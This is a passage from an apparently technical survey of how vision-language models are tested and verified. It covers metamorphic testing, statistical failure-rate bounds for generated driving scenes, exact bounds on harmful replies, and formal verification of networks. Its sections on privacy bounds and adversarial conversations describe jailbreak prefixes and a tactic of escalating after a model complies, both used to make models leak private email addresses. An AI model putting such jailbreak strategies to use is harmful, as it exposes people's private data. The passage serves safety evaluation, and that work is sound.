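| Changed image | correct | wrong |

The "original" image here has also been through the encoder and decoder, so all four versions share any distortion they introduce.

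The pattern can arise even if the two changes do not interact. Suppose the model prefers the correct answer by a margin of 2.0 in log-probability. The image change alone reduces the margin by 1.2, to 0.8, and the question change alone reduces it by 1.1, to 0.9. If the losses add up, the joint margin is 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.1 = −0.3, and the model gives the wrong answer. Duan and colleagues count a joint failure as an interaction only when the margin predicted this way is positive. Of the joint failures they could classify, 16.5% met this criterion. In the other 83.5%, the two losses together were enough to explain the error, so an evaluator who can see the model's scores could use the single-change tests to pick combinations likely to make it fail.

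Duan and colleagues used VLTest to test eight models on matching captions to images, judging statements about pairs of photographs, and answering questions. The task-specific models had 91 to 197 joint failures per 1,000 joint calls, and 98% of the starting examples had at least one. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 122 to 194 per 1,000 calls. In question answering, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had 250 and the 32-billion-parameter version had 176. VLTest starts only from examples that the model answers correctly and then tries hundreds of unusual variants of each one, so these numbers do not estimate how often users would see errors.

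For comparison, Duan and colleagues also ran the MetaRA relations that fit their setting. On the same question-answering models, these relations produced about 128 joint failures per 1,000 calls actually made, while VLTest produced about 185. The MetaRA relations had no new combinations left after about half the allowed calls.

### Invalid variants and false failures

A changed output is a failure only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Duan and colleagues use a second vision-language model as a judge to check this. It first decides whether the original answer is still correct for the variant, without access to the tested model's reply, and only then assesses the reply. The task-specific models gave 148,314 replies that differed from the reference answers, and the judge confirmed 81.7% of these as failures. In 14.8% the edit had changed the correct answer, in 2.1% the input was meaningless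 or the judge abstained, and in 1.4% the reply was correct but worded differently. Human annotators agreed with 89% to 95% of the sampled failures, depending on the task and the type of failure.

On the three models where Duan and colleagues switched off the filters, the confirmation rate fell from 81.6% to 71.8%. Without the filters, an evaluator who counted every changed output as a failure would report 39% too many failures. But the filters also discarded between 9% and 16% of valid variants, and any failures among those remain undiscovered.

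When a test changes both the image and the question, checking each change separately is not enough. In 8.3% of the cases with both edits, each edit alone preserved the correct answer but the combination did not. Suppose the left cup in a picture is crimson and the question is "Is the left cup red?" Making the cup slightly more orange leaves the answer at yes, and so does replacing "red" with "crimson". With both changes, the cup is orange-red and the question is "Is the left cup crimson?", so the correct answer is no.

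Invalid variants most distort scores that require success on every variant. In MM-R3, people judged 93% of a sample of rephrased questions and 86% of a sample of restyled pictures to be equivalent to the originals. Each picture has four restyled versions. If the invalid ones are spread independently, about 45% of pictures have at least one (1 − 0.86⁴), and a model could fail the all-variants test on those pictures only because a variant is invalid.

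Edits that should change the answer can also be invalid. Replacing "dog" with "cat" in a caption does not make the caption false if the picture shows both animals. The filters Lee lists remove duplicates and very short captions, but none compares the new caption with the picture.

### Consistent errors

Invariance tests also miss real failures, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every variant scores as perfectly consistent. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how much consistency and accuracy can differ. It uses the MM-R3 test set, which has 3,516 rephrased questions, 5,328 restyled pictures and 4,500 pictures with one object covered. Restyling may make a picture look like a mosaic or a painting, for example, or remove its colour, and the model has to describe the place shown. In the last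 group, a set of lines or a solid shape covers the object, and the model has to identify it.

Their method makes a model agree with itself. For each test question, it collects the answers to all variants, takes the most common one from the largest group of similar answers as a provisional label, and adjusts the model's weights for a few steps so that all the answers move towards it. The method never uses the correct answer. For Qwen2-VL, the results in per cent were:

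| Variants | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | 65.8 | 93.6 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| Restyled pictures | 61.7 | 99.1 | 21.1 | 22.6 |
| Covered objects | 34.6 | 99.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 |

With restyled pictures, almost all answers agreed after the adjustment, but more than three-quarters still counted as wrong. The accuracy measure is strict because it requires a two-sentence description to contain the reference label. A more lenient measure, the average similarity to the reference answer, rose from 39 to 46 out of 100, a small gain compared with the one in consistency.

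Worst-variant accuracy does not have this weakness, but it needs correct answers, which metamorphic testing was meant to do without. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) credits a survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), with describing the problem, and works out which errors a given set of edits can reveal without labels.

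### Which errors an edit can reveal

Khanbayov and Kurban study charts that a program draws from known data. The evaluator edits the data, redraws the chart and knows how the correct answer must change. If φ is that change, an edit that doubles every value has φ(a) = 2a. The model's error is a function e that turns the correct answer a into the answer the model gives. On the edited chart, the model answers e(φ(a)). The evaluator doesn't know a, so the only available prediction is to apply φ to the model's first answer, which gives φ(e(a)). The error is invisible exactly when

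e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)),

that is, when the error and the change commute, meaning that their order makes no difference.

Restyling a chart leaves the correct answer alone, so φ(a) = a and the equation holds for every error that does not depend on the style. Adding more restyled versions therefore never exposes such an error. Edits that change the answer can do so, but each has its own gaps. Take a bar whose true value is 40:

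| Model's error | Original (true value 40) | Restyled (40) | Doubled (80) | Raised by 60 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 10% too high | 44 | 44, as predicted | 88, as predicted | 110, predicted 104 |
| Reads 5 too high | 45 | 45, as predicted | 85, predicted 90 | 105, as predicted |

Together, a multiplication and an addition reveal every error of the form e(a) = αa + β. Multiplying the data by c leaves a discrepancy of β(1 − c), which is zero only if β = 0. Adding δ leaves a discrepancy of δ(α − 1), which is zero only if α = 1. If both discrepancies are zero, then e(a) = a and the model reads the value correctly.

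This proof assumes that the evaluator notices any discrepancy, but Khanbayov and Kurban allow a difference of 5%. If the evaluator raised the bar by 10 instead of 60, the model that reads 10% too high would answer 55 rather than the predicted 54, and the test would miss the error. The edits must therefore be of the right kinds and large enough to reveal such errors.

Swapping two labels on a chart is a poor test for label errors because it never reveals a model that consistently confuses those two. Moving every label one place along, with the last one going to the front, misses fewer errors. Six labels can be arranged in 720 ways, counting the correct one. Each edit misses the relabellings that commute with it, which number 48 for the swap and 6 for the shift. If all 719 wrong relabellings were equally likely, the swap would catch about 93% of them and the shift about 99%. On 150 real charts,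 the swap flagged 5.3% of label errors and the shift 44.0%, which supports using the shift. Khanbayov and Kurban present this eightfold gain as a match for the ratio of 48 to 6, but the agreement looks like a coincidence because that ratio compares the errors missed, not the errors caught.

When an edit should change the answer to a yes-or-no question, checking for that change cannot expose a model that always answers wrongly. Suppose a model confuses left and right, and is asked whether the left cup is red in the earlier picture, which has a red cup on the left and a blue one on the right. It answers no because the right cup is blue. After a mirror flip, the right cup is red, so it answers yes. The model passes the test because its answer changed, although both answers were wrong. Recolouring only the left cup green does expose the error, because the right cup is still blue and the model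 answers no again. Both edits change the correct answer from yes to no, so the correct answers alone don't show which edit will expose the error. Evaluators should therefore use several edits that change the correct answer in different ways.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about 900 generated charts. In 97 cases its answer was wrong but stable across eight restyled versions, so restyling alone could not detect the error. Edits that require a changed answer flagged 54% of these errors overall, but they also raised false alarms on 14% of correct answers. Multiplying the data flagged 57 of the 64 errors to which it applied, adding to the data flagged 48 of 64, and swapping two labels flagged 2 of 31. In 28 of the 97 cases, none of the edits revealed anything. These edits also need the data behind the image, which an evaluator rarely has for a photograph.

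Khanbayov and Kurban also sorted 200 wrong answers by hand, classifying 151 as having the form αa + β and 49 as label errors. The method detected 92% of the first group and 30% of the second. But any single wrong number fits that form. For example, reading 40 as 47 could mean adding 7 or multiplying by 1.175. The proof requires the model to make the same error on an edited chart, and sorting single answers cannot show that it would.

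### When the search finds no failure

A model that satisfies the chosen relations on a thousand variants may still violate them on others that a better search would find. Random pairing of unfiltered variants found a joint failure for 84.7% of Duan and colleagues' starting examples, while VLTest found one for 98.2% with the same number of calls. An evaluator using only random pairing would have reported no joint failure for about 15% of the examples, although most of those had one.

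Running a second search for comparison therefore helps. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) compares a genetic algorithm with random search on a model that identifies waste for an underwater robot to collect. Both searches combine up to six metamorphic relations at a time, and the genetic algorithm builds new combinations from the most promising earlier ones. If the more elaborate search finds no more failures than the random one, it may be a poor search, or there may be few failures to find. Running both on a model with a known defect can help distinguish these explanations.

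A thousand passes do not establish a failure rate either. The earlier calculation, in which 300 scenes without a failure gave a bound of 1%, assumed independent random draws from a stated distribution. It does not apply to VLTest's results, because VLTest tests image variants in a fixed order, starting with pairs of changes that the model has already handled correctly one at a time.

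## Bounding a failure rate over generated scenes and prompts

Suppose a generator draws 200 street scenes independently from a distribution D, and a model correctly identifies the pedestrian in every one. The true success rate p over all scenes in D is unknown, but a low p would make 200 successes in a row very unlikely. Clopper and Pearson used this reasoning to derive an exact bound in 1934.

### From a count to a bound

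The evaluator tests n scenes, counts k successes, and considers each possible value of p in turn. For each value, the binomial distribution gives the probability of k or more successes. If that probability is below α, the evaluator rules the value out. The lower bound is the smallest value that remains, and it solves

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenes out of n. The bound is wrong only if the evaluator has ruled out the true value of p, and results that lead to this occur with probability at most α. The 95% confidence therefore describes the procedure. If many evaluators ran such tests, at least 95% of their bounds would be correct.

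If every scene succeeds, the sum has only one term, and the equation becomes

pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n).

If all 200 trials succeed and α = 0.05, the lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/200), or 98.5%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which allows an error probability of α/2 at each end and lowers the bound to 98.2%.

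The same equation gives the sample size. To show a success rate of at least 99% without seeing a failure, the evaluator needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, or 299 scenes. Showing 99.9% takes 2,995. If the plan allows one failure, showing 99% takes 473 scenes. Even a model with a true success rate of 99.5% would usually fail the 299-scene plan, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through every scene without a failure.

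Small samples can leave a bound far from the observed rate. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests rules for when a language model should decline to answer, and allows one kind of error in at most 50% of cases. With Gemma 2 2B, one rule made this error in 8 of 22 cases (36%), but it failed because the upper bound on its error rate was 56%. Another rule made 6 errors in 22 cases and passed because its upper bound was 47%.

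### Independent draws and a plan fixed in advance

The binomial formula assumes that the n outcomes are independent and have the same success probability. Video frames usually break this assumption. If 200 frames come from ten drives, and the frames from each drive all succeed or all fail, the test contains only ten independent observations. If all ten succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is 74%.

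The tools around the model can also link the draws. Chaudhary and colleagues require every external tool to be stateless, so that nothing carries over from one draw to the next, and immutable, so that it behaves the same way throughout the test. A judge model violates the first condition if it keeps earlier answers in its chat session, and the second if its vendor updates it during the test.

The evaluator must also fix the sample size and scoring rules before seeing any results. If the model's true success rate is 99%, a batch of 299 scenes has a 5% chance of containing no failures. An evaluator who discards each batch that contains a failure and draws a new one, up to twenty batches in all, has a 64% chance of reporting a batch with none. Deleting "unrealistic" scenes after the model has failed on them also biases the result in the model's favor.

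Tuning needs separate data for the same reason. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) divides its examples into three parts: one for generating candidate prompts, one for certifying and choosing among them, and one for the final test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* fixes its thresholds before using the certification data. An evaluator who certifies several candidates on the same data and keeps the best should also divide α among them, because each could pass by luck.

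### A Lumos program, step by step

The first certificates of this kind for language models covered only text. Chaudhary and co-workers had earlier bounded how often a model's answers stay equivalent when a prompt changes "male engineer" to "female engineer", with random jailbreak instructions in front (a jailbreak is text meant to override a model's safety training). They also bounded how often a model correctly answers questions drawn at random from a graph of medical facts. Lumos puts such tests into a common language and extends them to images. Its program for braking in the rain works as follows:

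1. The program declares a graph with nodes for the vehicle, a barrier, an empty road, clear weather and rain. Edges labelled "ahead" connect the vehicle to the barrier and to the empty road.
2. It sets the statistical plan: 200 samples, α = 0.05 and the Clopper-Pearson method.
3. It picks either the barrier or the empty road at random, and combines it with the vehicle and the rain. This small graph is the scene in symbolic form.
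4. It turns the graph into a text command for Scenic, a language for describing random traffic scenes, such as a car 10 to 20 metres ahead. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, renders the scene as a camera image.
5. It sends the image to the model and asks, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"
6. It derives the correct answer from the graph: "yes" if the graph contains the barrier, otherwise "no".
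7. A judge compares the model's reply with the correct answer by matching strings, and records 1 or 0.

Lumos runs steps 3 to 7 two hundred times, each time from the same starting state but with new random numbers, and then computes the interval. If heavy rain hid a barrier, the recorded answer would still be "yes", as with the pedestrian hidden behind a lorry.

Chaudhary and colleagues wrote six such programs, for three tasks in two kinds of weather. The right-turn task shows a clear road and asks whether a right turn is possible. The object-recognition task shows an obstacle and asks whether a building blocks the route. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, open vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, with random token sampling switched off. These are the 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer:

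| Task | Weather at noon | LLaVA | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | clear | [0.89, 0.96] | [0.78, 0.88] |
| Right turn | hard rain | [0.50, 0.62] | [0.03, 0.10] |
| Braking | clear | [0.19, 0.30] | [0.49, 0.61] |
| Braking | hard rain | [0.58, 0.71] | [0.79, 0.90] |
| Object recognition | clear | [0.58, 0.73] | [0.76, 0.88] |
| Object recognition | hard rain | [0.48, 0.63] | [0.81, 0.91] |

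Qwen2-VL's right-turn answers changed the most, from 83.2% correct in clear weather to 6.0% in hard rain. LLaVA also did much worse at this task in the rain. But both models did better at braking in the rain, so rain does not simply make them worse at understanding a scene. It may make them more cautious, and so more likely to reject turns and recommend stops. Separate results for scenes with and without a barrier would help test this explanation.

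### How far the driving results reach

In the right-turn task, the correct answer is always "yes", so a model that always outputs "yes" would get 200 out of 200 and an interval of [0.98, 1.00] without using the picture. Object recognition has the same problem, because its correct answer is always "no". Scenes in which another vehicle blocks the turn would fix the first task, and scenes with a building across the road would fix the second.

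The wording of the right-turn question also affects what counts as an error. In one example, Qwen2-VL replied that a right turn was not advisable because visibility was poor, and the judge counted this as wrong because the road was clear. Chaudhary and colleagues call the model overly cautious in that example but elsewhere describe its right-turn answers in the rain as unsafe. Refusing a possible turn in heavy rain mostly just delays the vehicle, so the result is weak evidence that rain makes the vehicle dangerous, though it is strong evidence that rain changes the model's answers.

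Braking is the only task in which the correct answer varies, and its result is the most puzzling. If the barrier and the empty road are equally likely, a model that always gives the same answer is right about half the time. LLaVA's interval in clear weather is [0.19, 0.30], well below half. Either the model tends to say "stop" when the road is empty and "go" when it is blocked, or barriers were much more common than empty roads, or some of the reference answers did not match the pictures. An evaluator should rule out the last two before attributing the result to the model. The paper does show a real failure of this kind, in which LLaVA says the road is clear when a barrier is plainly in view.

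Every interval applies only to the distribution of scenes that Scenic and CARLA produced, so simulating more scenes would not show how the model responds to real rain on a camera lens. In the right-turn programs, the symbolic graph is the same on every run, and all the variety comes from how Scenic turns that graph into a concrete scene. To know what D contains, a reader therefore has to inspect the Scenic code as well as the Lumos program.

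The table contains twelve intervals, each with a 5% chance of missing the true value. The chance that at least one misses could be as high as 12 × 5% = 60%, and would be 46% if the misses were independent. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in the whole table can use α = 0.05/12 for each interval (the Bonferroni correction). Qwen2-VL's right-turn interval in the rain would then widen to about [0.02, 0.12], and its clear-weather interval would start at about 0.75, so the fall from clear weather to rain is far too large to be explained by multiple testing.

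The reported sample size of 200 does not fit all the results. With 200 equally weighted answers, the share of correct ones must be a multiple of 0.5%, so 83.2% is impossible, though it would fit 208 correct answers out of 250. The intervals [0.50, 0.62] and [0.49, 0.61] are also too narrow for 200 answers, which would give a width of about 0.14 at rates near 55%, but they would fit 250. LLaVA's object-recognition intervals, however, are too wide for 250 answers, so the number of scenes may have differed between tasks. These discrepancies do not threaten the main finding about rain, but an exact interval cannot be calculated without knowing the actual count.

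### Bounds over every possible reply

The driving test used one reply per image, which is enough when the model always gives the same reply. When a model picks tokens at random, a harmful reply with a small probability may never turn up in the sample. Nazeri and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt at two temperatures (a higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often). They saw four harmful replies at 1.0 and none at 0.7, so the lower bound on the probability of harm at 0.7 was zero.

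For models with available weights, an evaluator can calculate the probabilities of replies instead of sampling them. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, explore the tree of possible replies, starting with the most probable branches. Each run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying these along a branch gives the probability of a complete reply, and a deterministic judge then marks that reply as acceptable or not. At any point,

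lower bound = total probability of the replies found acceptable,
upper bound = 1 − total probability of the replies found unacceptable.

In BEAVER's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the judge rejects any reply that deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.58 and an unacceptable one with probability 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is in branches it has not resolved. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. There is no α because the calculation involves no random sampling.

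Nazeri and colleagues explore a similar tree but steer the search towards harmful replies. The probabilities of the harmful replies they find add up to a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm. Their method can therefore show that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

Chaudhary and colleagues combine BEAVER with random sampling of prompts to test whether a model reveals private email addresses. They take ten base prompts built from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, and put 50 random combinations of jailbreak instructions in front of each. BEAVER bounds the probability of a reply without a private address for each of the 500 prompts. These observations are numbers between 0 and 1 rather than successes and failures, so Clopper-Pearson does not apply. Lumos instead averages the 50 lower bounds and subtracts an empirical Bernstein margin, and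 averages the 50 upper bounds and adds one. With sample variance V and an allowed error of δ, the margin is

√(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The 95% intervals, averaged over the ten base prompts, are compared here with intervals from one sampled reply per prompt:

| Model | All possible replies (BEAVER) | One sampled reply per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | [0.39, 0.90] | [0.94, 0.99] |
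| Qwen3 (4B) | [0.52, 0.76] | [0.94, 0.99] |

If sampling and BEAVER use the same prompts, judge and decoding settings, a randomly sampled reply is safe with exactly the probability that BEAVER bounds, so the two columns should overlap. They do not, which suggests a difference in setup rather than many rare leaks that sampling missed. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the gap between the columns to decoding settings, because the sampled replies used the models' defaults, whereas BEAVER's bounds apply to sampling at temperature 1.

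The detailed results make that explanation doubtful for Qwen3. For three of its ten base prompts, the interval is [0.00, 0.21]. With 50 prompts, δ = 0.025 and no variance, the Bernstein margin alone is 0.21. BEAVER must therefore have found, for all 150 of these prompts, that almost all the probability was on replies containing private addresses. A lower temperature would normally make these replies even more common. If the sampled replies came from the same prompts, about 30% of them should have leaked an address, but at most 6% did. One possible explanation is that the two evaluations counted leaks differently, and running both judges on the same replies would show whether they did.

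Chaudhary and co-workers also conclude, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The 24% is one minus the average upper bound of 0.76. The average upper bound is also 0.76 without jailbreak instructions, and the same three base prompts account for it, so these results do not show that the jailbreaks increased the risk. The stated confidence is also too high. Each of the ten upper bounds may fail with probability 2.5%, so we can only be 75% confident that they all hold.

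### How failures spread over the prompts

An average failure rate of 10% can mean that every prompt fails one time in ten, or that one prompt in ten always fails. To separate these cases, Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky when its probability of an acceptable reply is below 0.9. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 adversarial prompts before running any verification, counted those that BEAVER proved risky, and used the count to compute a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval. In the toxicity test, the 95% interval for the share of prompts that BEAVER proves risky was [0.14, 0.23] for Qwen3-4B and [0.90, 0.96] for Gemma-3-12B.

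BEAVER leaves some prompts undecided, and these count as not risky. The lower end of each interval is therefore a valid lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end is not a valid upper bound. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER left about a third of the toxicity prompts undecided, so the true share could be well above 23%.

On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that sampled whole replies and added up their exact probabilities, with fewer runs of the model. The tests covered replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens, because the tree grows quickly with length. BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities for every next token, which outside evaluators can't get from most commercial models. The version that Chaudhary and colleagues describe worked only for properties where no later token can undo a violation. The revised version checks complete replies, so it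 accepts any deterministic judge.

### Average rates and chosen inputs

Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical guarantees the strongest attainable. Their best argument is that some failures are inevitable in a very large input space. If a model sometimes fails on S, no verifier can prove that it never does. A failure rate is still meaningful, and an evaluator can estimate it for any model that answers queries.

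The objection is that a failure rate describes inputs drawn at random, whereas an attacker chooses them. Suppose an evaluator takes a twenty-token question, randomly samples three million of the roughly 475 billion variants that differ from it in two tokens, and finds no failure. The failure rate is then below one in a million with 95% confidence. An attacker needs only one variant that makes the model fail, and this bound allows up to about 475,000 of them.

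Including attacks in D only partly answers the objection. The jailbreak combinations in the privacy test represent an attacker who shuffles a known list of instructions, not one who studies the model and writes a new instruction. One Lumos program comes closer to the second kind of attacker by modelling a conversation that asks for something more harmful after the model complies and something less harmful after it refuses. The resulting bound still applies only to that strategy, and a more skilful attacker can succeed more often.

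The claim that nothing stronger is attainable is also overstated, because BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt involve no sampling error, and certificates based on voting over noisy copies cover every change within a set radius of an image while needing only query access. Neither kind of guarantee measures how often a car will misjudge a wet road, which a failure rate does. For a driving model, a regulator could reasonably ask for a failure-rate bound over weather and traffic, and per-image certificates for signs that someone might tamper with.

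## Proving a property by bounding the network's computation

To prove a property for every input in a set, a verifier passes the whole set through the network at once, because even a tiny interval around each pixel value contains far too many images to run individually. It starts with the range each input can take, works out a range for every later quantity, and checks whether the lowest possible margin is above zero. The computed ranges must contain every value that can occur, but they may be wider than necessary. If they are much too wide, the verifier can't prove the property even when it is true, so most research in this area focuses on narrowing them without too much extra computation.

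### Interval bounds

Consider a toy fusion step that combines one image feature x and one text feature t into a score:

score = 0.05 + ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(x + t − 0.9).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Suppose that x can be anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and t anywhere in [0.2, 0.4], and that the evaluator wants to prove that the score is always positive. Interval arithmetic works through the formula one operation at a time:

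1. x − t lies between 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.
2. x + t − 0.9 lies between −0.3 and 0.1.
3. The first ReLU therefore lies in [0, 0.4] and the second in [0, 0.1].
4. The score is at least 0.05 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.05 and at most 0.05 + 0.4 − 0 = 0.45.

The lower bound of −0.05 is negative, so it does not prove that the score is always positive. But no allowed pair of features gives that score. To reach it, x would have to be 0.4 in the first ReLU and 0.6 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it tracks only the range of each quantity and ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. The true minimum is 0.05, at x = t = 0.4. In a deep network, this kind of information is lost at every layer, and the ranges can soon become too wide to prove anything.

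### Linear bounds

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) keep more of this information by bounding each quantity with linear functions of earlier ones. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights are already linear, so in a simple network only the ReLUs need approximating. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

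The upper line connects the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over the range of z. If that range does not cross zero, ReLU(z) equals either z or 0 throughout it, so the verifier can represent the ReLU exactly.

In the toy example, x − t is never negative, so the first ReLU equals x − t. The second has l = −0.3 and u = 0.1, so it is at most 0.25(x + t − 0.6). Substituting both gives

score ≥ 0.05 + (x − t) − 0.25(x + t − 0.6) = 0.20 + 0.75x − 1.25t.

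Now x appears only once, so the verifier cannot give it two values. The bound is lowest at x = t = 0.4, where it equals 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0. This improves on −0.05 but still does not prove that the score is above zero.

A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find the slopes α that give the best final bound. It would not improve the bound here, because the calculation uses only the upper line, whose slope is fixed.

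### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can divide the set into parts and bound each part separately. This is branch and bound. Splitting the image feature at 0.5 is enough for the toy example, even with plain intervals:

| Image feature | x − t | x + t − 0.9 | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6], unsplit | [0, 0.4] | [−0.3, 0.1] | −0.05 |
| [0.4, 0.5] | [0, 0.3] | [−0.3, 0] | 0.05 |
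| [0.5, 0.6] | [0.1, 0.4] | [−0.2, 0.1] | 0.05 |

Every allowed x is in one of the two halves, so the score is always at least 0.05.

The choice of split affects how many splits the verifier needs. If it splits the text feature at 0.3 instead, the half with t in [0.3, 0.4] still has a lower bound of −0.05, so the verifier must split again. Davis et al. (2026) study lookahead strategies, in which the verifier examines the effects of candidate splits before choosing one. They report consistent speedups in the verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

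A verifier can also split on the sign of a ReLU's input. When x + t ≤ 0.9, the second ReLU is zero and the score is 0.05 + x − t, which is at least 0.05. When x + t ≥ 0.9, the score is 0.95 − 2t, which is at least 0.15. This suits images better than splitting input ranges, because halving the range of every value in a 32-by-32-pixel color image would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts. Splitting on ReLUs can also produce too many cases, since 30 ReLUs with undecided signs have about a billion sign combinations, but a good bound often proves the property for many of them at once.

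*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reduces the work further by using linear bounds to cut away parts of the input set. In the toy example, the bound 0.20 + 0.75x − 1.25t is positive everywhere except at the corner x = t = 0.4, so only that point remains to be checked. The score there is 0.05. The α,β-CROWN team, which developed the method, says in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that the method more than halved problem size and running time on one kind of control problem.

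Interval and linear bounds are sound because the computed range always contains the true one, so they never prove a false property. They are incomplete because they can fail to prove a true property, as both did here. Branch and bound over ReLU signs is sound and can also be complete for ReLU networks. Once every sign is fixed, the network is linear, and the verifier can find the exact minimum for that case. There are finitely many cases, so it settles every property given enough time. In practice, even a complete verifier often reaches its time limit and returns "unknown".

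### Why transformers are harder

In a transformer, each token has three vectors, called its query, key and value. Attention multiplies one token's query by every token's key to get scores. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The query and the keys may both be uncertain, so the verifier has to bound their products.

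Suppose a query q lies in [1, 2], two keys k₁ and k₂ each lie in [0.9, 1.1], and both values are exactly 1. The output must then be exactly 1, because any weighted average of 1 and 1 is 1. Interval arithmetic gives a much wider range:

1. Each product, qk₁ or qk₂, lies between 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and 2 × 1.1 = 2.2.
2. Treated separately, the two products can differ by up to 1.3. But the same q multiplies both keys, so the true difference, q(k₁ − k₂), is never more than 0.4 in either direction.
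3. With a difference of up to 1.3, softmax gives each weight a range of [0.21, 0.79]. With the true difference, it would be [0.40, 0.60].
4. Adding the two weighted values gives an output in [0.43, 1.57], because interval arithmetic also ignores the fact that the weights sum to 1.

An output with no uncertainty has acquired a range wider than 1 in a single attention step.

Linear bounds keep some of the missing information, but a product of two uncertain quantities is not linear. A standard lower bound for qk in this example is

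qk ≥ 0.9q + k − 0.9.

The right-hand side is too low by exactly (q − 1)(k − 0.9). The error can therefore reach 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, the product of the widths of the two ranges. If either q or k is fixed, the error is zero.

This affects cross-attention, where the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. If only the image can change and earlier layers process the text separately, the queries in the first cross-attention layer are constant. The scores are then linear in the keys, and the verifier loses precision only in the softmax and when it multiplies the weights by the values. If the question can change too, each score is a product of two uncertain quantities, and doubling both ranges quadruples the largest error in the bound above. After this layer, each text token depends on both inputs, so later layers multiply quantities whose uncertainty comes from both the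 image and the question. Ordinary self-attention has the same effect in models such as Qwen3.5, where one transformer processes image and text tokens together.

Text also tends to produce wide ranges from the start. If the question may contain either "this" or "the", an interval that covers both word vectors also includes many vectors that correspond to no word.

### From sentence classifiers to vision transformers

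*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers, which derives linear bounds for attention. DeepT (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, 2021) uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms, which record when two quantities vary together. Both methods were developed for small text classifiers.

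VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, has included vision transformers since 2023, in a benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team designed. The benchmark has two models that classify CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels and show ten kinds of object. The models have two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% and 62% of the test images correctly. The designers replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. For each query, a verifier must determine whether the label stays correct when every pixel value can change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

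In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 queries (62.5%) within the limit of 100 seconds per query. PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT 67. The designers had removed images on which a strong attack succeeded and images that a simple CROWN-like method could already verify, so these figures are not certified accuracies. They show how much the tools can add on difficult cases. The benchmark is a weak test of soundness, because a tool that always returned "proved" would receive a full score unless another tool found a counterexample.

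Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition lists a CLIP-type encoder among its benchmarks. Another benchmark's image generators include vision transformers, but only five input numbers vary: the distance to a vehicle and four that control the surroundings.

### What the competition tools can verify

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025 and one withdrew. The organisers ran the remaining seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and nine extended ones. The time limits for all the queries in a benchmark could add up to at most six hours. These are the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on five of the benchmarks:

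| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

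The tool settled every query about VGG16, the largest network, even though it has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a query is to settle. Some of the VGG16 queries change only a single pixel, so far less uncertainty passes through the network. VGG16 also has no attention layers.

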